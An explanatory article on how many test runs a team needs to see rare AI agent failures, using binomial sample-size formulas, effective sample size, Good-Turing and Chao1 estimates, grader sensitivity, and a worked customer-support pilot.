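# How Many Test Runs It Takes to See Rare AI Agent Failures, and How to Estimate the Failure Types Not Yet Seen

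## What a pilot can and cannot show about rare failures

In a pilot, a team lets an AI agent handle a few hundred conversations or tasks, judges each one, and uses the results to decide whether to release the agent more widely. Trials of this size reliably reveal common failures, but they reveal rare ones only by chance. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations has a 33% chance of appearing in a pilot of 400 conversations. If the agent then handles 50,000 conversations a month, that failure will occur about 50 times in each.

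The gap is wider still for the largest systems. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at the AI company Anthropic) compares typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions of queries a day that deployed language models receive. The paper gives two reasons why failures can follow a clean test. Real users may send queries unlike those in the test (distribution shift), or they may send the same kind of queries in such large numbers that failures too rare to appear in the test still occur. Better test material helps with distribution shift but not with scale. To deal with scale, a team needs more runs or a sound way to reason from the runs it has to those it has not seen.

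### Agents, runs and failure types

An AI agent is software that connects a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, to outside tools. In customer support, the tools might be the order database and the payment system. At each step, the model sends either a message to the customer or a command to a tool. The software runs the command and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the conversation ends or a human takes over. An agent can therefore do damage by acting as well as by stating something false.

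A run is one complete conversation or task, however many steps it takes, and all counts below are of runs. A grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each run failed and assigns each failure to a named category, or failure type, such as "refund issued to the wrong account". The frequency p of a failure type is the probability that a randomly chosen production run shows it.

The value of p depends on both which customer makes which request and randomness in the model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Jones and colleagues measured this randomness by sampling many outputs for one fixed query and calculating the share that showed the behaviour in question. For many queries the share was small but not zero, often below 1 in 100. They studied single queries, not agent runs, but a run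 is a chain of such outputs, so the point presumably applies even more strongly to runs. An agent that handled a request properly once in a pilot may still fail on it one time in 200.

### Three questions

Before the pilot, a team can ask how many runs it needs to see a failure of a given frequency. It first chooses a frequency that matters to it, such as once in 1,000 runs, and then calculates the sample size. The 33% above is part of that calculation.

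A pilot gives the team a list of failure types and a count for each. Two quantities measure what is missing from that list. The first is the probability that the next run shows a failure type that did not appear in the pilot. This is the missing mass, which Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, defines as the total probability of everything absent from the sample. The second is the number of unseen types. A larger number of unseen types does not always mean a larger missing mass. For example, one unseen type with a frequency of 1 in 100 contributes more missing mass than fifty unseen types with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 each. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability and Chao1 estimates the number, and both use the types that appeared only once or twice in the pilot.

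If a failure the team feared never occurs in the pilot, its true frequency could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 1,000. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the frequency could be before a clean pilot would be surprising. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who compile medical evidence, recommends checking two things when a trial reports no harm: how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both checks also apply to agents. A pilot with no observed failures is weak evidence that failures are rare if the grader misses most of them.

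The tools for these questions come from codebreaking, ecology and medicine. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) credits Alan Turing with the central idea, which he had in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, where Good was his statistical assistant. German naval operators picked three-letter groups from a book, and the codebreakers needed a probability for each of the 17,576 possible groups from limited records (Zabell, 2023, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*). With Turing's permission, Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) as a problem about sampling animals, without mentioning the ciphers. Ecologists had meanwhile met the same problem. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) described a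 collection of Malayan butterflies with 620 species, 118 of them represented by one specimen each. Physicians came to the subject through trials in which no patient had suffered a given harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, places the first discussion of the rule of three in the medical literature in 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged the rule on surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for endoscopic operations.

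### Random sampling and independence

Nearly all of this arithmetic rests on two conditions about how the runs came into the pilot.

In a random sample, every production run has the same chance of being included. Most production runs lie in the future, so a team cannot strictly draw such a sample and instead uses current requests that it has reason to think are similar. A pilot with the company's own staff as customers does not meet that standard, and enlarging it would not help. In the butterfly study, Corbet remarked that collections from equatorial islands usually contain few species that fly at twilight, presumably because collectors go out by day. More daytime collecting would not have fixed that, and a support pilot that runs only in office hours similarly misses people who write at midnight. Corbet also noted that, in temperate climates, catches from one part of the year usually do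 not apply to the rest of it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for AI, where data from a beta test can partly correct a distribution shift, but not one that develops over time.

Runs are independent if, once p is known, the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another, as with coin tosses. Runs made while the payment system is down are not independent, because they fail together. Reusing test requests can also break independence, though less obviously. Suppose a team writes 40 requests and gives each to the agent ten times, and the request alone determines whether the failure occurs. The team has 400 runs but an effective sample size of only 40, so its chance of seeing the 1-in-1,000 failure is 4%, rather than the 33% that 400 independent runs would give.

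### The binomial model

Where both conditions hold, each run shows the failure with probability p and does not show it with probability 1 − p. Because the runs are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that none of n runs shows the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 400, this is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.67, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is about 0.33.

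The full model gives the probability of any number of occurrences k:

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. For the same failure in the same pilot of 400, the formula gives 67.0% for no occurrence, 26.8% for one, 5.4% for two and 0.8% for three or more. The average is n × p, here 0.4 occurrences per pilot. In a production month of 50,000 runs at the same failure rate, the average is 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so roughly 19 months in 20 would bring between 36 and 64 occurrences. The failure would therefore occur dozens of times in almost every production month, even though about two pilots in three would miss it.

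Runs can be treated as flips of the same coin, even though some requests are much harder than others, as long as each run uses a fresh, randomly drawn request. Before the request is drawn, the run's chance of failure is the average over all requests, which is p. The comparison fails only when the same hard request, or the same outage, affects several runs.

### An invented pilot

The worked examples from here on use a hypothetical pilot. A company tests a customer-support agent on 400 independent runs. The grader finds that 46 of them (11.5%) failed and assigns each failed run exactly one of 12 failure types. The counts by type are 14, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

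| Times the pilot showed the type | Number of failure types | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 14 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 46 |

The four types seen exactly once are singletons (f1 = 4), and the three seen exactly twice are doubletons (f2 = 3). The agent did not disclose another customer's data, the failure the company fears most, in any of the 400 runs.

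Five types account for 36 of the 46 failed runs, while more than half of the types appeared only once or twice. Good's 1953 paper opens with a warning that when a species has appeared only a few times in a sample, its share of the sample is a poor estimate of its share of the population. The same problem affects a failure type seen once in 400 runs, such as "refund issued to the wrong account", if the team estimates its frequency as 1/400, or 0.25%. If an agent had ten failure types, each with a true frequency of 1 in 1,000, a pilot of 400 runs would show about three of them. The team would estimate each of those at 0.25% or more, at least two and a half times too high, and the others at zero. The total for the ten types would be right on average, but each individual estimate would be wrong.

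### What a 95% upper bound means

The observed failure rate of 11.5% comes from one sample, and another 400 runs would have given a somewhat different figure. The true rate might be higher, and the 95% upper bound is the highest rate that a 95% confidence procedure does not rule out, given the data.

The procedure tests candidate failure rates one at a time. If the true rate were 13%, about one pilot in five would show 46 failures or fewer, so 13% is compatible with the company's result. At 16%, fewer than one pilot in a hundred would show so few. By convention, a rate is treated as implausibly high if fewer than 5% of pilots would show so few failures. For 46 failures in 400 runs, that excludes rates above about 14.5%.

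The 95% describes how often the procedure works over many uses. If a thousand teams each ran a sound pilot and computed such a bound, at least about 950 of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rates of their agents. The rest would be too low, and those teams couldn't tell from their own data.

To calculate the probability that the company's agent fails in fewer than 14.5% of runs, the team would need both the pilot data and an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the pilot began. The confidence procedure makes no such assumption, so its 95% is not that probability. This misreading is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value. The team's best guess for the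 failure rate is still 11.5%, not 14.5%.

The bound applies only to production runs like those the pilot sampled, as judged by the same grader. It does not cover a new product line or failures that the grader did not recognise. It also holds for only one rate at a time, so if a team computes separate bounds for twenty failure types, one of them may well be too low.

The same reasoning applies to the data disclosure that never occurred, with zero in place of 46. If disclosures happened in 1 of every 1,000 runs, two pilots in three would still show none. The procedure rules out a frequency only when that share is 5% or less, so the company cannot yet exclude this one, which would mean 50 disclosures a month at 50,000 runs a month.

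## Drawing the sample and deciding what counts as one failure type

A team that reports 46 failures in 400 runs has already decided which tasks to run and how often, whose requests to use, what counts as one failure type, who grades the runs, and whether to keep the agent unchanged during the pilot. Any of these choices can change the result by more than the sampling error that a confidence bound accounts for.

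### Repeated tasks and repeated users

Teams often run each test task several times. This helps them learn how erratic the agent is on a given task, but it reveals little about tasks outside the set. In the earlier example of 40 requests run ten times each, the request alone determined the outcome. Usually the outcome also depends on chance, so the effective sample size is between the number of tasks and the number of runs.

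Let m be the number of runs per task and r the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. If r is 0, the runs are independent. If r is 1, all runs of a task end the same way. Then:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of the observed failure rate. If a failed run scores 1 and any other run scores 0, each score has variance p(1 − p), and the observed rate over n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. With m runs per task, each run has m − 1 other runs of the same task, and each of those adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The variance of the observed rate becomes p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r)/n, the same as for n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent runs.

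Suppose the company had run 80 tasks five times each, with r = 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 400 runs count as about 133 independent runs. With the same failure rate of 11.5%, the 95% upper bound would rise from 14.5% to about 17%. The effective sample size could never exceed 80/0.5 = 160, however often the company ran those 80 tasks, so further repeats would add little, and a new task nearly always adds more information than another repeat of an old one.

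A run of a randomly chosen task fails with probability p = 11.5%. If the correlation r between runs of the same task is 0.5 and one run has failed, another run of that task fails with probability p + r(1 − p), or 56%. The company can estimate r from its own pilot. Five runs of 80 tasks contain 800 pairs of runs of the same task. If both runs failed in 51 of those pairs, the rate is 6.4%, compared with 1.3% (11.5% squared) if runs were independent. The excess of about 5 percentage points, divided by p(1 − p) = 10.2%, gives r = 0.5. An estimate from so few failing tasks is rough. Each failure type also has its own r, near 1 for a failure that an oddly written address always triggers and near 0 for a random slip.

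The formula describes the precision of a rate, and it somewhat underestimates the chance of seeing a rare failure at least once. For the 1-in-1,000 failure with r = 0.5 and 80 tasks run five times each, the formula gives an effective sample of 133 independent runs, which would have a 12% chance of showing the failure. The actual chance is 14% if a few tasks fail half the time and the others never do. It is 21% if half of the failures come from tasks that always fail and the other half occur at random. If all 400 runs were independent, the chance would be 33%.

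The same reasoning applies when one person supplies many runs, since people tend to repeat their phrasing and bring similar problems. Twenty volunteers who hold 20 conversations each produce 400 runs. If r is only 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the runs count as about 138 independent ones. A weak correlation across many runs per person can reduce the effective sample size as much as a strong correlation across a few.

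If users contribute unequal numbers of runs, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared run counts divided by n. Suppose one customer holds 100 conversations and 300 others hold one each. Then m is 25.75, and with r = 0.1 the 400 runs are worth about 115 independent runs. Keeping only one of the first customer's conversations would leave 301 independent runs and give a more precise estimate of the overall rate.

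Published failures cluster in a similar way. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) collected 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The episodes came from 467 bug reports and proposed code changes in 229 projects, and 301 of the 467 supplied more than one episode. Failures in carrying out actions made up a larger share of this collection than of a second set of 397 failures from research papers. Treating every record as independent gave an interval of 41.3 to 54.1 percentage points for the difference. Resampling whole projects and papers gave 40.7 to 55.9 points, which is about a fifth wider. The clustering therefore reduced precision about as much as discarding 30% of the records would. The loss was moderate because the median project supplied only three episodes and the largest supplied 8.9% of the total.

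### Whose requests the pilot uses

More runs can make up for correlation, which reduces the effective sample size, but not for a pilot that samples the wrong people. Suppose the agent fails in 11.5% of conversations with customers but in only 5% of conversations with the company's employees, who know the product names and the returns policy. A pilot of 400 employee conversations would show about 20 failures and an upper bound of 7.2%. With 4,000 employee conversations, the bound would fall to about 5.6%, which is further from the customer failure rate but looks more reliable because the sample is larger.

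Many teams now use a language model to play the customer, so they can run thousands of test conversations cheaply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much this changes the results. They took 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, and had 451 people play the customers instead of a simulator. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators gave the same agent higher success rates, up to 77.8%. A team using the simulator with the highest success rate would have seen about six failures for every ten it would have seen with people.

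The simulated customers were easier for the agent to serve than the human ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. Simulators also tended to give more of the needed details at once, so the agent rarely had to work with an incomplete request. The human participants were paid to act out a written role, and real customers, with their own money at stake, may behave differently from them too.

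*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a team cannot correct for the simulator by raising its failure rate by a fixed factor. The study used 18 τ-bench retail tasks of graded difficulty and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded in 39.0%. Simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the first group and overestimated it on the second. Some of the first gap may be chance, because the difficulty levels rested on only five simulated runs per task. Replacing one simulating model with another also moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

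The mix of failures also changed, which matters more for counting failure types. The agent gave missing or incorrect information in 31.4% of simulated conversations and in 12.2% to 23.6% of those with people, depending on the group. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of simulated conversations, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% with people. The singletons and doubletons from a simulated pilot therefore reflect the failures that this simulator provokes. Simulators are still useful for comparing many versions of an agent cheaply, but a bound on the production failure rate needs runs that resemble production. Zhou and colleagues suggest following up simulated tests with people on a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases.

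If the pilot contains every kind of request but in the wrong proportions, the team can correct the proportions. It divides requests into classes, estimates the failure rate in each, and weights each rate by that class's share of production traffic:

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here wᵢ is the production share of class i and pᵢ is the failure rate in that class. Suppose the company's 400 runs had come from volunteers, who avoided payment disputes:

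| Request class | Pilot runs | Failed runs | Failure rate | Share of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 240 | 12 | 5% | 50% |
| Returns | 120 | 18 | 15% | 30% |
| Payment disputes | 40 | 16 | 40% | 20% |

The raw rate is 11.5%, and the weighted rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 15%. Weighting raises the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, from 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points, because more than half of the new estimate comes from 40 conversations. A team that knows its traffic shares in advance can avoid some of this increase by giving the difficult classes more runs from the start.

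Classes can also describe people. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with US speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the second group supplied 10% of a pilot's conversations and 40% of those in production, the pilot would overstate success by 3.4 percentage points. The weights correct only for the classes the team defined. Volunteers who ask about payment disputes may still bring simpler disputes than other customers.

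Weighting cannot correct for a class of requests that is missing from the sample. Suppose 2% of production requests are in a language that no pilot run used. The pilot places no limit on their failure rate, so they could all fail and add 2 points to the overall rate. If the bound of 14.5% applied to the other 98% of traffic, the overall bound would be 0.98 × 14.5% + 2% = 16.2%. The missing class matters much more for a failure that never appeared, such as disclosing another customer's data. Even 100,000 clean runs from the other classes would leave the overall bound at 2% or more, which is at least 1,000 conversations a month at 50,000 runs a month.

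To get below 2%, the team needs other evidence. The team could show that the software passes every request in that language to a human before the agent can act, or it could test the missing class separately. Even a 10% upper bound on that class's failure rate would cut its contribution from 2 percentage points to 0.2.

### Where one failure type ends and the next begins

The grader sorts failed runs with a codebook, which lists and defines the failure types. Two competent people can write different codebooks for the same 46 failed runs. Suppose one of them splits the type seen four times, "wrong return deadline", by product line into one type seen twice and two types seen once. The same person also splits the type seen three times into one seen twice and one seen once. The other person merges two types seen once, "refund issued to the wrong account" and "refund issued twice", into "refund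 error", and moves a third type seen once into the type seen nine times.

| Codebook | Failure types | Singletons (f1) | Doubletons (f2) | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer | 15 | 7 | 5 | 46 |
| As graded | 12 | 4 | 3 | 46 |
| Coarser | 10 | 1 | 4 | 46 |

The agent, the runs and the failure rate are the same in all three rows. The number of singletons ranges from 1 to 7, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass ranges from 0.25% to 1.75%.

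*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a system that makes it possible to check how much codebooks differ in practice. It uses language models to apply grounded theory to records of agent runs. In grounded theory, a method from the social sciences, researchers label incidents, group the labels into categories, and revise the categories against new data until new data add no more categories. In AutoTraceGT, one model labels the incidents in each run and attaches a supporting quotation. Another groups the labels from a batch of 30 runs into categories, and a third compares those categories with the codebook so far, adding or merging as needed. The process stops after two consecutive batches in which additions make up less than a fifth of the changes.

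The researchers applied AutoTraceGT three times, to separate sets of runs, for each of 12 combinations of dataset and language model. They scored the similarity of codebooks by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, with a maximum score of 1. Codebooks from the same combination averaged 0.923. This does not mean that 92% of the types match, because the median for codebooks from different combinations was 0.791. Codebooks with almost identical content can also differ in their number of types. AutoTraceGT's instructions favour merging a new category into an existing one. When the researchers gave adding and merging equal weight, one codebook grew from 20 categories to 26, an increase of 30%. Its similarity to the original was 0.957, higher than the average for reruns.

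Human experts had listed the failure types in three collections of failed runs, and AutoTraceGT's categories covered 75% of those types for household tasks, 74% for general-assistant tasks and 91% for online shopping. The experts' lists contained a match for 60%, 63% and 89% of AutoTraceGT's categories, respectively. Two reviewers examined the 17 categories without a match, judged all of them to be real behaviours, and agreed that 14 were failures, so the experts had missed some failure types that were present in the runs. A language model decided which categories matched, and its decisions agreed reasonably well with those of two people who checked 100 pairs.

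Codebooks overlap much less across different kinds of work. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) generated codebooks for six domains and found that any two shared, on average, 14% of their combined types. They argue that there is no true list of failure types to discover, and the AutoTraceGT results fit this view. If it is right, the number of unseen failure types is meaningful only for a particular codebook. A team can still usefully ask how many more types its own codebook would need after 50,000 runs, provided it applies the same rules to the pilot and to production.

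The team should write down its rules for splitting and merging failure types before it counts anything. Li and colleagues offer a workable set. They merged labels that described the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signs, or remedy. For example, a call to a payment tool could fail because the agent invented an account number or because the payment provider had an outage. These need different remedies, so they are two types. Severity is another good reason to split. A disclosure of customer data should have its own type, however rare, and not be counted as "incorrect information".

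They added a new type only when several GitHub records showed the same mechanism. This keeps a codebook tidy, but it does not suit a pilot that will feed these estimates, because it removes newly discovered types seen only once, and the estimates of unseen failures depend on how many of those there are. A pilot team should keep one-off types in its list until it has done the calculations.

Even with written rules, graders will disagree. In their early trials, Li and colleagues measured agreement between labellers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After they refined the definitions, a second person independently labelled 150 GitHub failures, and agreement on the failure type reached 0.65. A team can check how much such disagreement affects its results by having two people sort the failed runs separately and calculating f1 and f2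 from each version. If the conclusions change, the team should report both sets of results.

### What the grader misses and what it flags wrongly

A grader's sensitivity to a failure type, s, is the share of its real occurrences that the grader recognises. A type with frequency p then enters the counts at a rate of s × p. If s is 0.6, a 1-in-1,000 failure is counted at a rate of 6 in 10,000, and its chance of being counted at least once in the pilot's 400 runs drops from 33% to 21%. The team would need 400/0.6, or about 667, runs to restore the original chance. If s is 0, the grader will never count the failure, however many runs the team does.

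Sensitivity can be low even for graders in wide use. The automatic check in τ-bench compares the final state of the database with the expected one. Zhou and colleagues asked the people who had played the customers to judge the conversations too. They rated 33% of the conversations that the check scored as successes as unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of those it scored as failures as successful. Combined with the 63.6% success rate, these figures suggest that the check caught only about a third of the conversations that left the customer with less than a full solution. People also miss failures, since a satisfied customer cannot see that the refund went to the wrong account, so a pilot needs to check both the records and the conversation.

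Some failures escape every check a team has. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 such incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. In one incident, error messages ended up in a file of collected notes, and the language model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at a technology company, which the user received as a normal daily digest. In another, 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months and so could never fail.

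A person reading the output found about 70% of these failures. Wu also went back over 15 incidents and asked whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. They would have fully caught none, and in 12 cases the problem belonged to a category that nobody had thought to check. The study covers one system, and its operators classified the incidents without independent reviewers. It also includes only incidents that someone eventually noticed and explained, so it omits any failures that were still silent. A pilot has the same limitation. Good-Turing and Chao1 estimate what the grader would find in more runs, so they exclude failures that the grader cannot recognise.

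A team can measure s for a known failure by mixing, say, 50 conversations that contain it into the material to be graded and counting how many the grader flags. Wu found the 67 empty checks in a similar way, by deliberately breaking parts of the system to see whether each check would fire. Planted failures tend to be clearer than natural ones, so the measured rate is probably an upper limit on s.

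Graders also raise false alarms. If a is the share of sound runs that the grader wrongly marks as failed, the observed failure rate is:

observed rate = s × p + a × (1 − p), so p = (observed rate − a) / (s − a)

With s = 0.8, a = 0.02 and an observed rate of 11.5%, the true rate is 12.2%. The grader has missed about ten failed runs and counted about seven sound ones as failures, so the errors almost cancel in the total but not in the list of failure types.

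False alarms distort the count of singletons more than the other counts. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of sound runs would produce three or four false alarms among the company's 354 sound runs. If each had a different explanation, each would be recorded as a type seen once, and they could account for nearly all of the four singletons. Missed failures can raise or lower the singleton count. With s = 0.8, a type that occurred twice has a 64% chance of being recorded twice, a 32% chance of being recorded once and a 4% chance of being missed entirely. A type that occurred once has a 20% chance of being missed.

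The easiest remedy is to have a second person reread every run behind a singleton or doubleton, which is ten conversations in the company's pilot. This removes false alarms but doesn't find failures the grader missed, so the team should also reread a random sample of the runs that passed. If it rereads 50 of the 354 passing runs and finds two failures, the grader probably missed around 14 in the whole pilot.

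### Changing the agent during the pilot

If a team fixes the agent partway through a pilot, the runs before and after the fix test different versions. Suppose the company changes the agent's instructions after run 250, when 36 runs have failed, and sees 10 failures in the remaining 150. The total is still 46 in 400, but 11.5% is not the failure rate of either version. The old version failed in 14.4% of its runs and the new one in 6.7%. Only the last 150 runs test the version the company will release, and they have a 14% chance of including a 1-in-1,000 failure. The first 250 runs contained no data disclosure, but that is evidence about the old instructions.

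A changed prompt, model or tool therefore starts a new population, and n goes back to zero. The counts by type also restart, since a fix can remove one failure type and introduce another. Cemri and colleagues revise their codebook against recent runs whenever the system changes. If a team has good reason to believe that a small change, such as a new greeting, leaves payment failures unaffected, it can pool the runs from before and after the change for those failures. It should state this assumption, because the pilot data alone rarely have enough failures to test it.

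The agent in Wu's study could switch automatically among eight model providers when one was unavailable, so different runs could use different models. The team should record which model, instructions and tools handled each run, and fix the model to a dated version where the provider allows it. They should do the same for the grader, because if it became stricter halfway through, the agent would appear to have got worse.

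Rerunning the old requests on the new version is a reasonable way to rebuild the sample, except for the requests whose failures the developers used to write the fix. The new version will probably do better on those than on similar requests the developers haven't seen, so fresh requests of the same kind should replace them.

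## How many runs are needed to see a failure of a given frequency

Since n independent runs all miss a failure type of frequency p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of them shows it is:

chance of seeing the type = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To plan a pilot, a team chooses the chance it wants, c, and solves for n. Setting the expression equal to c gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c. Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − c), so:

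n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If a failure type occurs in 1% of runs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1 runs, which rounds up to 299.

| Frequency of the type | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for an 80% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 3% | 23 | 53 | 99 | 152 |
| 1% | 69 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
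| 0.1% | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% column is close to 3/p, and a failure ten times rarer needs about ten times as many runs. A 1-in-1,000 failure has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs. It occurs once on average, but in some pilots of that size it occurs two or three times and in others not at all.

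Most teams have a fixed number of runs and need to know how rare a failure they can expect to see. The last column of the table below gives the lowest frequency at which a failure type still has a 95% chance of appearing.

| Pilot size | Type at 5% | Type at 3% | Type at 1% | Type at 0.1% | Type at 0.01% | Frequency seen with 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 runs | 79% | 60% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
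| 100 runs | 99% | 95% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 400 runs | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 33% | 4% | 0.75% |
| 3,000 runs | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |

The common advice to read 100 traces (step-by-step records of runs) therefore suits failures that affect 3% of runs or more. The company's 400 runs would almost certainly include any failure that happens once in 100 runs. Both tables assume that runs are independent and that the grader recognises every failure. If runs are not independent, n is the effective sample size, and if the grader misses some failures, p is the failure's frequency multiplied by the grader's sensitivity.

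### Seeing a type often enough to diagnose it

One refund to the wrong account proves that the agent can make this mistake, but it may not show why. The customer might have had two accounts or corrected an order number halfway through, or the model might have made a random error. Three or five examples make it easier to see what the cases have in common.

The number of runs needed to see a failure type at least k times depends on the chance of seeing it fewer than k times. For small p, that chance depends almost entirely on the average number of occurrences, λ = n × p. The chance of no occurrence is about e^(−λ), and the chance of exactly one is about λ × e^(−λ). The team has a 95% chance of seeing the type at least twice when these two chances add up to 5%. Solving (1 + λ) × e^(−λ) = 0.05 gives λ = 4.74, so n = 4.74/p. Adding the chances of two, three and four occurrences in turn gives the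 other rows.

| Occurrences wanted | Runs for a 95% chance | Type at 1% | Type at 0.1% | Chance that 400 runs show a 1% type this often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 3.0/p | 299 | 2,995 | 98% |
| At least 2 | 4.7/p | 473 | about 4,740 | 91% |
| At least 3 | 6.3/p | 628 | about 6,290 | 76% |
| At least 5 | 9.2/p | 913 | about 9,150 | 37% |

Seeing five examples of a failure takes only about three times as many runs as seeing one, because a pilot that is nearly certain to show one example will usually show several. The company's 400 runs are enough to discover a 1% failure, but the chance that they will include five examples of it is only about one in three.

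Once a team has a first example, it can also write similar requests and see which ones fail, which often takes fewer runs to diagnose the failure. The team cannot include those runs when it estimates the failure's frequency, because it chose the requests for being likely to fail.

### Seeing every type on a list

Suppose the company lists ten failures that it wants the pilot to reveal if they exist, each with a frequency of at least 1%. With 400 runs, each has a 98% chance of appearing, but the chance that all ten appear is about 83%.

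To find the sample size for K types, start with the chance of missing one of them, (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of missing at least one of the K is at most K times that, even if some types tend to occur together. Setting K × (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving gives:

n ≈ ln(K / 0.05) / p

For types at 1%, this is about 300 runs for one type, 530 for ten and 760 for a hundred. The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the list because each extra run reduces the chance of missing each type on it. If the frequencies differ, p should be the lowest of them. One type at 0.1% on a list of ten would raise the requirement from 530 runs to at least 3,000, however frequent the other nine are.

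### Choosing the frequency to look for

All of these formulas need a value for p, and a team can get one from the amount of damage it is willing to accept. Let V be the number of production runs a month, D the average cost of one failure, and L the monthly loss that the company would tolerate from that failure type. The highest tolerable frequency is:

p = L / (V × D)

If each refund to the wrong account costs the company $60 on average in lost money and staff time, and the company would accept losing $1,500 a month this way, it can tolerate 25 wrong refunds a month. At 50,000 runs a month, p is 25/50,000, or 0.05%. It would take 5,990 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. The 400-run pilot would have an 18% chance.

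If the company cannot do 5,990 runs, it can lower the cost of failures or the number of customers. Capping the refunds that the agent may issue without approval might cut the average cost to $20. That would raise the tolerable frequency to 0.15% and lower the requirement to 1,996 runs. Alternatively, the company could release the agent to fewer customers at first. At 5,000 runs a month, the tolerable frequency is 0.5%, and 598 runs are enough. The 400 runs it already has would support a release of about 3,350 runs a month. The required number of pilot runs is roughly 3 × V × D / L, so it grows in proportion to both volume and cost.

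The $1,500 applies to a single failure type. If the company wants to limit its combined loss from ten types to that amount, it has to divide the budget among them, which requires a larger pilot.

For the most serious failures, the formula gives sample sizes that no pilot can reach, so finding them requires methods other than random sampling. If the company could tolerate one disclosure of another customer's data a year, p would be 1 in 600,000, and the pilot would need about 1.8 million runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that for the largest systems even a one-in-a-billion failure matters. Random sampling would need about three billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once.

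### The five-user rule in usability testing

Researchers in usability testing have argued about the same formula for more than thirty years. In a usability test, people try out a website or device while observers list the problems that come up. Each participant costs money, so developers want to know how few they need.

Robert Virzi, of GTE Laboratories, published early answers in 1990 and 1992. In one study, 20 people used an electronic calendar and ran into 40 problems in total. He drew random subsets of the participants and calculated the share of the 40 problems each subset had found. On average, four or five people found about 80%.

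Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, extended this to 11 studies, five of them user tests and six of them inspections in which evaluators judged an interface against established principles. They fitted one curve to each study:

problems found by i people = N × (1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

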